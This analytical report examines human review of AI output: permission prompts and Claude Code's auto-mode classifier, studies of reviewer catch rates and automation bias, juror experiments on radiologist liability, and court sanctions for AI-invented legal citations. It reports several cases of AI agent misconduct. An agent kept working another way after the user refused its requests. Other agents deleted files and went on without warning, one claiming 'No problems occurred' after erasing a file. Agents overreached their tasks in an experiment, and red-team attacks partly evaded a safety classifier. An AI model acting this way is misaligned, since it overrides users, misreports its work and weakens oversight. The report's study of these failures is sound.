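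But a rejected plan often means only that the user wanted something different, so the 39% figure doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step in a plan. Many of these users also chose plan mode themselves, so they may be unusually willing to review. The contrast suggests that developers value reviews that let them direct the work, but it is weaker evidence that they value reviews meant to prevent harm.

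The practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed also pay attention selectively. 33.6% said they skim permission requests, and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Only 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, which is low if the demand for review is supposed to come from employers.

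Deadlines reduce attention further. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read any of it. Another refused several requests from Codex, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still complying with his refusals. Users who experience this may reasonably conclude that refusing isn't worth the trouble.

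These are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers found through professional contacts and social media. People with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to respond.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and made it generally available on 10 July. The new default for individual and Team plans took effect on 14 August. To give administrators time to review the change, Anthropic exempted Enterprise customers and companies that connect their own software to Claude or use it through cloud platforms such as Amazon's.

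According to Anthropic's Claude Code changelog for 28 September, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now start in auto mode "on every plan and provider" unless someone has chosen another mode. On 22 October, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would soon make the same change on individual and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before their default changed.

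Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health data, still start sessions in Manual mode, which keeps the permission prompts. Their developers can switch to auto mode themselves. This is the best sign in the rollout that legal exposure can keep a review feature on by default, though Anthropic doesn't explain the exception.

Administrators elsewhere can restore much of the old arrangement, but it takes three settings. They can make Manual mode the starting mode, but developers can leave it with a keystroke unless the administrator also disables auto mode. A third setting stops developers from bypassing checks. An administrator who disables auto mode but forgets to block bypassing might push impatient developers towards working without any checks.

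A more selective option is to require prompts for particular actions. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example of a rule that makes the agent ask before it sends code to a shared repository or opens a pull request. The classifier can't approve these actions in the user's place. Administrators can forbid an action outright, and developers can't override that. But if administrators only add the action to the classifier's default block list, a developer can write a personal exception.

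Enterprise customers got a delay and a set of switches, but prompts did not remain the default. The delay may owe less to their demands than it seems, because Anthropic was working with its cloud partners on the change, and until 19 September the classifier's checks could add to an Enterprise customer's bill. Anthropic changed the default nine days after introducing a version without that charge.

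The customers that Anthropic chose to profile mostly wanted fewer prompts. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Gusto, a software company for small businesses, adopted auto mode partly because tired engineers were increasingly tempted to bypass checks entirely. Companies that disabled auto mode would be unlikely to appear in a marketing article, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there are.

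Even these enthusiasts keep some human review. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had started building his own substitute for the prompts. A small model approved routine actions, which made up about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. He dropped the project when auto mode arrived, but he still checks reviews of colleagues' code by hand before they are sent. A Garner manager stops the agent from sending messages or emails without approval. A Gusto engineer leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each command himself, because "you're still responsible for what happens".

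These people behave much as the economic rule predicts, paying for review where a mistake would be expensive or would affect someone else.

### Whether manual approval prevented more harm

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and in auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports a gap at every level of severity it tested.

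Even if Anthropic's figures are accurate and the model graded every session correctly, the comparison can't establish that the modes themselves caused the gap. If they did, a company that requires manual approval is getting more accidents as well as more interruptions.

The percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, the rates would be about 6.3% and 2.4% despite equal harm in both. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

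Users also chose their own mode. If many developers switch to manual approval for live infrastructure, as the Gusto engineer does, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because more of them involve systems where one is possible. An opposite bias arises because auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do damage.

It is also unclear how much human review took place in the manual sessions. A developer with a broad allow-rule for Python sees no prompt when the agent runs a Python script, whereas auto mode ignores such rules and sends the script to the classifier. Some of the difference between the modes may therefore come from commands that no person looked at. That would be a good argument against broad allow-rules, but it would be little evidence of how well people review the commands they do see.

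A better test would assign developers to a mode at random and count harmful actions across all their sessions. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoids self-selection by giving people and the classifier the same dangerous commands.

### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* comes from researchers at two American universities and Microsoft Research. They have no commercial stake in any of these products, except that Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot. They collected 290 public reports about 13 coding agents from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub pages where users report faults. Of these, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and the rest describe weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause harm.

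Agents overwrote or deleted files, or leaked secrets such as passwords. In 42% of the cases with harm or a demonstrated attack, the effects reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on without warning the user, and in one it reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

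The researchers listed human review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't make the command's effects clear. Some reports belong to both groups. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The counts of 80 and 31 are not enough to conclude that prompts are the safer choice, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind took place, and people may be more likely to post about an agent that wiped a drive unattended than about a command they approved themselves. The reports also end in the month when Anthropic first previewed auto mode, so the 80 cases mostly show what happens with no checks and provide very little evidence about automated review.

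The 31 cases show that a prompt can fail even when the user reads it. Paying more attention wouldn't help much if the screen doesn't show which files a command will change. The researchers therefore built YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for sensitive, irreversible steps, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

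This is more like reviewing a plan than reviewing a command, because the developer makes one decision about a result they can understand. A tired developer might still accept the final list of changes without reading it, but the original files would stay unchanged until then.

### Logs and limits instead of prompts

Developers ask for review features but seldom for more prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what an agent may do. One respondent wanted to confine the agent to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. A minority, 22.4%, refused to give blanket permission and preferred a prompt each time.

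Keeping more records won't necessarily lead to more review. In the same survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. A log is more useful to a security team that can search it for one type of event than to a developer who must read all of it.

Anthropic has added some of what such a team would need. Since 15 October, customers who export Claude Code's activity records have been able to tell whether a fixed permission rule or the classifier, which is a model, allowed a command. This helps auditors trace each decision. On 21 October Anthropic added a separate record of every action that a rule, the classifier or the sandbox had blocked or flagged. It withdrew that record six days later without giving a reason.

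## Experiments on catching errors and assigning blame

Experiments with planted errors, unlike usage records, can directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Researchers have also tested whether people review more carefully when they must answer for the result, and whether jurors are more lenient about an error if the person who made it followed a more thorough procedure.

### One dangerous command in each session

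In Anthropic's study of paid testers, 143 of the 1,053 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command that the research firm had planted partway through their session. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because testers also missed about five in six dangerous commands early in a session. In the earlier worked example, review pays for itself at a catch rate above 10%, so the average tester would be worth the money but one who had answered 50 prompts would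 not.

The testers also added very little to what the classifier caught. They stopped six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. If their successes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. Together, the two checks would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Six is a small number, but the result fits the worry that people also have trouble seeing the errors software misses.

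There are good reasons to doubt that developers at work would perform as badly as the testers did. The testers had none of their own code at stake and no employer to answer to. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The dangerous command never ran, and some testers may have guessed that nothing they approved could do any damage.

Earlier research suggests that such conditions matter a good deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work. Another three of the nine also gave specialists realistic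 tasks, but their evidence of automation bias was much weaker.

Specialists can also catch errors that software misses. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of brain scans from several medical centres, radiologists diagnosed all 45 cases of bleeding that the AI missed, and the AI detected all 12 that the radiologists missed. A radiologist can look at the scan itself, whereas a developer facing a permission prompt sees only a command and has to work out what it would do.

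Anthropic also gains from the result, which it published in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. That is a reason to look at what Anthropic chose to measure, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. The published comparison omits how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate.

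The classifier's score varies with the test. It missed 11% of the planted commands but 17% of the cases in Anthropic's earlier test on real overreach by its agents. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, attacked it with synthetic examples, it missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic had seen some of those attacks by then, but the classifier also improved on a set Anthropic had not seen. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to be strong evidence that an ordinary prompt is a poor safeguard when the person answering it has little at stake. It is weaker evidence that the same is true for an engineer working on a live database.

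### Why catch rates vary so much

Paid strangers have done much better at other kinds of checking, so having no stake in the work can't fully explain the testers' failure. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence of automation bias. The researchers paid 2,784 online workers £1.95 each to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had written them all and planted the errors.

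The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures count, even though every screen displayed those rules.

Checking was these workers' whole job, and four of the last seven figures were wrong. The coding testers, by contrast, had a task to finish, and the one dangerous command came among routine prompts. Judging a shell command is also probably more like applying the emissions rules than comparing two numbers, since the prompt doesn't show the right answer. Buyers can expect review to work better when the tool puts the evidence beside the output, as a legal research product does when it links a citation to the decision.

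The experiment also complicates the advice to make disagreement easy. Having to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure led workers to correct fewer errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was therefore no worse, at 68% against 66% for the others. Whether the extra step does harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A bank that loses far more from a missed error than from a false alarm should avoid the extra step.

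Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a chance at a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10%, but this made no clear difference. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or the workers may already have been doing their best. Workers' attitudes to AI, measured in a survey a week earlier, mattered more. An employer that gives review work to its most enthusiastic AI users may therefore be choosing the wrong people.

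*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment on permission prompts for everyday tasks. The analysis covered 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

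Some participants approved or refused every action. Others decided only on the actions a model passed on to them. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of these categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Permission design | Prompts per person | Share of overreach approved when prompted | Share of all overreach blocked |
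|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Person writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually approved the action. Only the difference between writing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. It is unclear why the people who wrote rules approved more. They saw prompts only for actions they had chosen to be asked about, so they may have been more open to those actions from the start.

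For buyers who want to combine automated and human review, the most interesting result is that the model sent all seven overreaching actions to a person, but the participants then approved 46% of them. Claude Code's classifier normally blocks an action itself, so its catch rate doesn't depend on a tired user rejecting the action. The model's cases were easy, however, and Yan cites a separate stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

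Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreach, more than four times the coding testers' catch rate. Each prompt described the action in plain language and gave the recipient or the amount of money, and no participant had to answer more than 18. But the two figures measure different things, because overreach in this study meant doing something the user hadn't asked for, and some of it was harmless. Most participants were happy for the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance.

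Other approvals are harder to explain by personal preference. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle several example actions. Those who later wrote rules received 56 prompts to approve overreaching actions that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They also felt as much in control as the other participants, so a company would not learn which design protected it best by asking staff whether they felt in control of an agent.

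Requiring an agent to ask before a risky action leaves the decision to whoever is using it, though an administrator may consider this a cautious compromise between allowing the action and forbidding it. If the action is never necessary, forbidding it is safer. In Yan's study, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

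### Whether accountability makes people check

The case for named reviewers rests on the assumption that people check more carefully when they must answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Participants performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed, and those held accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer automation bias errors.

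*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, unless the experimenters held them accountable.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put trained pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Those who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experiment imposed, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and these pilots may be careful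 people who would have checked under any rules. Pilots are also responsible for an aircraft every working day, so an experimenter's instructions may add little to the accountability they already feel. Asking lawyers or doctors to sign an additional form may have a similarly small effect.

Experience helps some professionals catch AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from the AI strongly influenced inexperienced radiologists and led them to recommend more follow-up examinations. Very experienced radiologists mostly resisted them. A company that assigns review to junior staff because their time is cheaper may therefore catch fewer errors.

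Keeping a record of an AI's results can even make human review worse. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI's results would be saved in two of these sessions but not in the third.

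In four of the 12 cases, the AI result was normal but the patient had cancer. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers when working without AI. When shown the wrong result, they missed 33.0% if they believed it would stay on file and 26.7% if they believed it would not, though the difference between those two rates could easily be due to chance. In the other eight cases, the AI result was abnormal but the patient was healthy. The radiologists recommended an unnecessary scan in 51.4% of these cases when working without AI, 86.0% when they believed the result would stay on file and 80.5% when they believed it would not.

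Bernstein and colleagues conclude that radiologists are less willing to contradict the AI, even when it is wrong, if the disagreement will be recorded. This was a small pilot at one site with only five radiologists in the analysis, since a sixth had seen through the cover story, and nobody risked a real lawsuit. Still, the result casts some doubt on the assumption that an audit trail makes reviewers more careful. It may also make them more concerned with protecting themselves, and agreeing with the AI can look like the safe choice.

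A different feature, a box drawn around the suspicious area in each X-ray the AI flagged, seemed to help radiologists catch cancers the AI had missed. With boxes, they missed 20.7% of the cancers it had wrongly called normal, compared with 33.0% without boxes. The X-rays it called normal had no boxes, so the researchers suggest that boxes on the others left the radiologists more attention for these. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

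Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note a related problem outside medicine. People often try harder and decide better when they must justify themselves, but they may also choose what they expect the person judging them to accept, so the effect of accountability depends on what that person rewards. Employees who must explain themselves to a manager only when they overrule the software have a reason to agree with it. The manager can give them a reason to look for errors by checking whether they catch planted ones.

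### How jurors judge a review that failed

Jurors may give doctors the same reason to agree. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

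| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. When the AI had found it, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was 17 percentage points higher than when the radiologist had worked alone. An AI that agreed with the radiologist made no reliable difference. A hospital that buys such a tool may therefore catch more bleeds but be in a weaker legal position when its radiologists miss one.

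Disclosing the AI's error rate helped the defence. In the brain bleed case, learning that half of the AI's positive results were wrong reduced support for the patient by 24 points, even though the radiologist had done nothing differently. The effect was much smaller in the cancer case, about six points. Hospitals still have a legal reason to ask vendors for measured error rates, and they also need those rates to decide how much to trust the tool.

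Other experiments suggest that agreeing with an AI protects doctors more generally. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated an earlier American study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and extended it to Germany. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy and rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the physician had either followed or rejected the advice.

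American participants gave a physician who chose the standard dose an average rating of 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had advised otherwise. For the nonstandard dose, the averages were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's support therefore raised the average rating by about 0.4 points for either dose, a modest difference that may not carry over to verdicts. German physicians, whose opinions carry great weight in German malpractice cases, also thought it more reasonable to accept a recommendation of standard care than to reject it.

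A human reviewer is useful only because they sometimes overrule the AI. If jurors and experts are harsher on doctors who overrule it and turn out to be wrong, liability discourages doctors from doing so. Baird, one of the researchers behind the juror studies, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients are then harmed by anxiety and extra tests.

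The same researchers then asked whether a different procedure would protect the radiologist. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with a possible stroke whose brain scan the AI correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, only after seeing the AI's result; in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after.

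Of the jurors who heard about a single reading, 74.7% sided with the patient against the radiologist, compared with 52.9% of those who heard about two readings. The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the extra reading had caught nothing.

This gives a rough idea of *b*, the liability benefit in the rule for a single review. Suppose that losing such a case would cost a hospital $1 million and that its chance of losing equals the share of jurors who side with the patient. Reading the scan twice would reduce the expected payment from $747,000 to $529,000. If one scan in 5,000 led to such a case, the saving would be about $44 per scan, enough to pay for almost nine minutes of a radiologist's time at $300 an hour. If only one in 50,000 led to such a case, the saving would pay for less than a minute.

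A hospital may therefore have good reason to pay for double reading whether or not the practice finds more bleeds. Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the study, told Penn State that such findings help hospitals weigh costs against benefits when deciding whether to buy an AI product or direct doctors to follow a certain workflow.

The calculation depends on a short written story, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although lawyers presumably settle with a likely verdict in mind. The jurors in the experiment were judging a doctor who had looked at a scan twice. They might be less impressed by an office worker who clicked "approve" on an AI agent's command, especially if the log showed that the approval took two seconds.

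The 2025 experiment used the same brain bleed case, and 56.3% of its jurors blamed a radiologist who had worked without AI. That is close to the 52.9% who blamed one who read the scan twice. The samples were separate, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a second reading mostly removes the extra blame for contradicting a correct AI, and that it may leave the radiologist no safer in court than one who worked without the tool.

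The researchers also presume that double reading improves accuracy, because the radiologist forms an opinion before the AI can influence it, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*. The X-ray experiment gives this some support, since the radiologists missed very few of the four cancers until they saw a wrong AI result. But they might still have changed a correct first opinion after seeing the AI's answer. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says more research is needed and the best way to compare workflows is to have radiologists read the same cases under each one. Such studies take a lot of time and money, whereas the mock trial needed only 282 people and a written case.

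## Court sanctions and citation checking in legal software

Lawyers face a more direct penalty for unreviewed AI output than the radiologists in those mock trials. A named lawyer signs each brief, anyone with a good legal database can check whether a cited case exists, and a judge who finds a false citation can sanction the lawyer without anyone having to sue. If liability creates demand for review features in any profession, it should do so in law.

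### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs most civil filings in American federal trial courts. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its arguments are supported by existing law or by a good-faith case for changing it. The committee responsible for the rule wrote in 1993 that it makes people "stop-and-think" before they make a claim. Signing a filing is therefore somewhat like approving a permission prompt, but a lawyer who signs carelessly can lose money or the right to appear in court.

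Judges have applied Rule 11 to AI without changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case about decisions invented by ChatGPT, Judge Castel of the Southern District of New York saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" in keeping their filings accurate. He imposed a $5,000 penalty and made the lawyers write to their client and to every judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion. He also held their firm jointly responsible, which Rule 11 requires unless the circumstances are exceptional. The rule limits a sanction to what will deter the same lawyer and others from repeating the conduct, so a fine may be small even when the filing caused a lot of trouble.

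The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model ethics rules most states follow in some form, addressed AI in Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion issued in July 2024. A lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification" could breach the duty of competence, according to the opinion as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task, and the ABA did not quantify it.

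Appeals courts have their own rules, which have much the same effect. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, based in New Orleans, considered requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It received 13 comments, many from people who argued that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents, and dropped the idea. The certificate would have given firms another reason to want a record of each check.

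### Three appellate orders from 2026

The Fifth Circuit soon had to enforce its existing rules in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Elrod (2026) listed 16 invented quotations and five other misstatements in one reply brief. For example, the lawyer wrote that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award, when it had upheld one. She at first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", but the court checked the summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. It fined her $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

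In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer was appealing a man's prison sentence. The lawyer had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, the AI assistant from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, and then spent six hours adding to the draft it produced. The judges first became suspicious because the file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results". Every authority in the briefs was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources he cited, and he misstated what two of the decisions held. He admitted his mistake promptly and had no disciplinary record in 40 years, but the court still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

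In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case in the Ninth Circuit, the opening brief cited two nonexistent decisions and attributed quotations to two real ones that don't contain them. The law firm said it banned generative AI and required its writers to check their citations. But those writers were law graduates without a licence, and a licensed lawyer signed the brief although none had read the cases it cited. When the two lawyers in charge learned that cited decisions could not be found under the names given, they told the court that the citations were typographical errors.

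The court fined each of them $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether they used AI for a filing, name the tool, and certify that the signer has reviewed the document and that its citations exist. The firm has hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief its writers prepare. In this case, the threat of sanctions created demand for a human reviewer, and the court's account mentions no new software.

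The Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer who cites an invented case breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally doesn't matter whether a machine or a person invented it. Lawyers therefore need to check the whole finished document, whichever tools they used. A product that verifies only its own vendor's output does not check text that a colleague has pasted in from ChatGPT.

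Courts also imposed these penalties for dishonesty. The Ninth Circuit wrote that the suspension reflected the lawyers' repeated lack of candour, and that an early apology might have led to a lighter penalty. The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from four days earlier and concluded that courts agree on the duty to verify but disagree on how harshly to enforce it. The Tenth Circuit fined one lawyer $1,000 in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a Mississippi case in which both sides cited invented authorities and the judge removed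 all four lawyers.

The typical fine is too small to justify the cost of careful reading. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and reading the relevant part of each takes ten minutes. At $300 an hour, that costs $1,000. If skipping it carries a 5% chance of a $3,000 fine, the expected loss is only $150. The chance of a fine would have to reach one in three to match the cost of reading. But if a suspension would cost the lawyer $100,000 in fees, a 1% chance of one is enough. Lawyers who read their cases to avoid punishment are probably thinking more about their clients, their licence and their name in a published order than about the fine.

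### What Charlotin's database counts

By 10 October 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill downloaded the data two days later and found that 885 of the American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026.

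Many of the 2,184 entries record only a warning or an order to explain. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 list a professional sanction and 158 list a monetary amount of more than one dollar. The median amount is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000, but these figures include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees.

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI, so the database's count also can't show whether AI-assisted briefs are getting better or worse. If lawyers used AI for ten times as many briefs and the share with errors halved, the number of briefs with errors would still rise fivefold.

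The count has grown fairly steadily this year. It rose from about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 1,455 in mid-May, or slightly more than five new entries a day. From May to October it grew by about five a day. Most of the acceleration therefore seems to have happened in 2025, when courts issued about 90% of the first 712 decisions. However, the pace may partly reflect how quickly Charlotin and the people who send in cases can add them.

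Most of the lawyers in the database come from small firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025, and looked up the size of each firm. Of the 129 firms and government offices, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. Court records named the AI tool in 34 cases. Half of those involved ChatGPT, but tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis also appeared.

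Most American law firms are small, so they would make up most of the list even if every firm made errors at the same rate. The 90% figure therefore doesn't prove that small firms are more careless. Large firms may also have staff who catch errors before filing. Pfefferkorn suggests that heavy caseloads and a lack of support make checking harder for lawyers in small practices.

### Four checks and the tools that make them

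Products on the market divide citation verification into four checks: whether the case exists, whether a quotation from it is accurate, whether the case supports the lawyer's claim, and whether it is still good law or a later decision has overturned it. Checking whether the case supports the claim takes the most judgment.

In *Farris* and *Fletcher*, the lawyers mostly attached false quotations and holdings to real cases, so checking whether the cited cases exist would have caught few of the errors. The Ninth Circuit warned that such errors may do more harm in the long run than invented cases, because judges and opponents are less likely to notice them.

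Lawyers have been able to check for free whether a cited case exists since at least April 2024, when the nonprofit Free Law Project announced a service that extracts the citations from up to about 50 pages of text and compares them with a database of nearly ten million (Lissner, 2024). The service was designed for programmers, but anyone could also type a citation into a legal search engine.

Vendors added more ambitious products after sanctions became common. Clearbrief, whose software works inside Microsoft Word, launched its Cite Check Report in December 2025. According to LawSites, the program finds each citation, looks for the source in legal databases and compares any quotation with the original. It then scores how closely the lawyer's sentence matches the source and flags low scores. A reviewer opens the flagged sources, notes what they did about each warning and saves the report as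 a PDF. Clearbrief also checks references to evidence, which matters because AI can invent facts as well as citations. ChatGPT made up police testimony in a New Mexico murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

BriefCatch, which makes editing software for lawyers, released RealityCheck in March 2026. According to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026), the tool first compares case names, courts and volume numbers with legal databases, without using AI. An AI model then checks the quotations and assesses whether each case supports the claim. The lawyer sees a green, yellow or red label with an explanation. BriefCatch's *RealityCheck* page also lists subtler errors the tool looks for, such as a dissenting judge's view presented as the court's decision.

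Thomson Reuters has built citation checks into its legal research tools. *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (Colbert, 2026) describes a citation ledger that tracks the sources CoCounsel uses and confirms that it read each one. KeyCite, an older Westlaw service, warns when a later decision has overruled part of a case. Deep Research Verify, launched in February 2026, lists every claim in a CoCounsel research report beside the passages that should support it. The Canadian version also flags claims whose support looks weak, according to Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal* (2026). A separate program, Litigation Document Analyzer, checks whole briefs, including an opponent's, for misstatements of law.

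| Tool | Case exists | Quotation is accurate | Case supports the claim | Still good law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Law Project lookup | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clearbrief Cite Check Report | Yes | Yes | Scores the match | Not advertised |
| BriefCatch RealityCheck | Yes | Yes | Yes, using AI | Not advertised |
| Thomson Reuters citation ledger | Tracks the sources CoCounsel used | Not advertised | Not advertised | Left to KeyCite |
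| Thomson Reuters Deep Research Verify | Yes, for CoCounsel's reports | Shows the source passage | Shows passages; flags weak support in Canada | Left to KeyCite |

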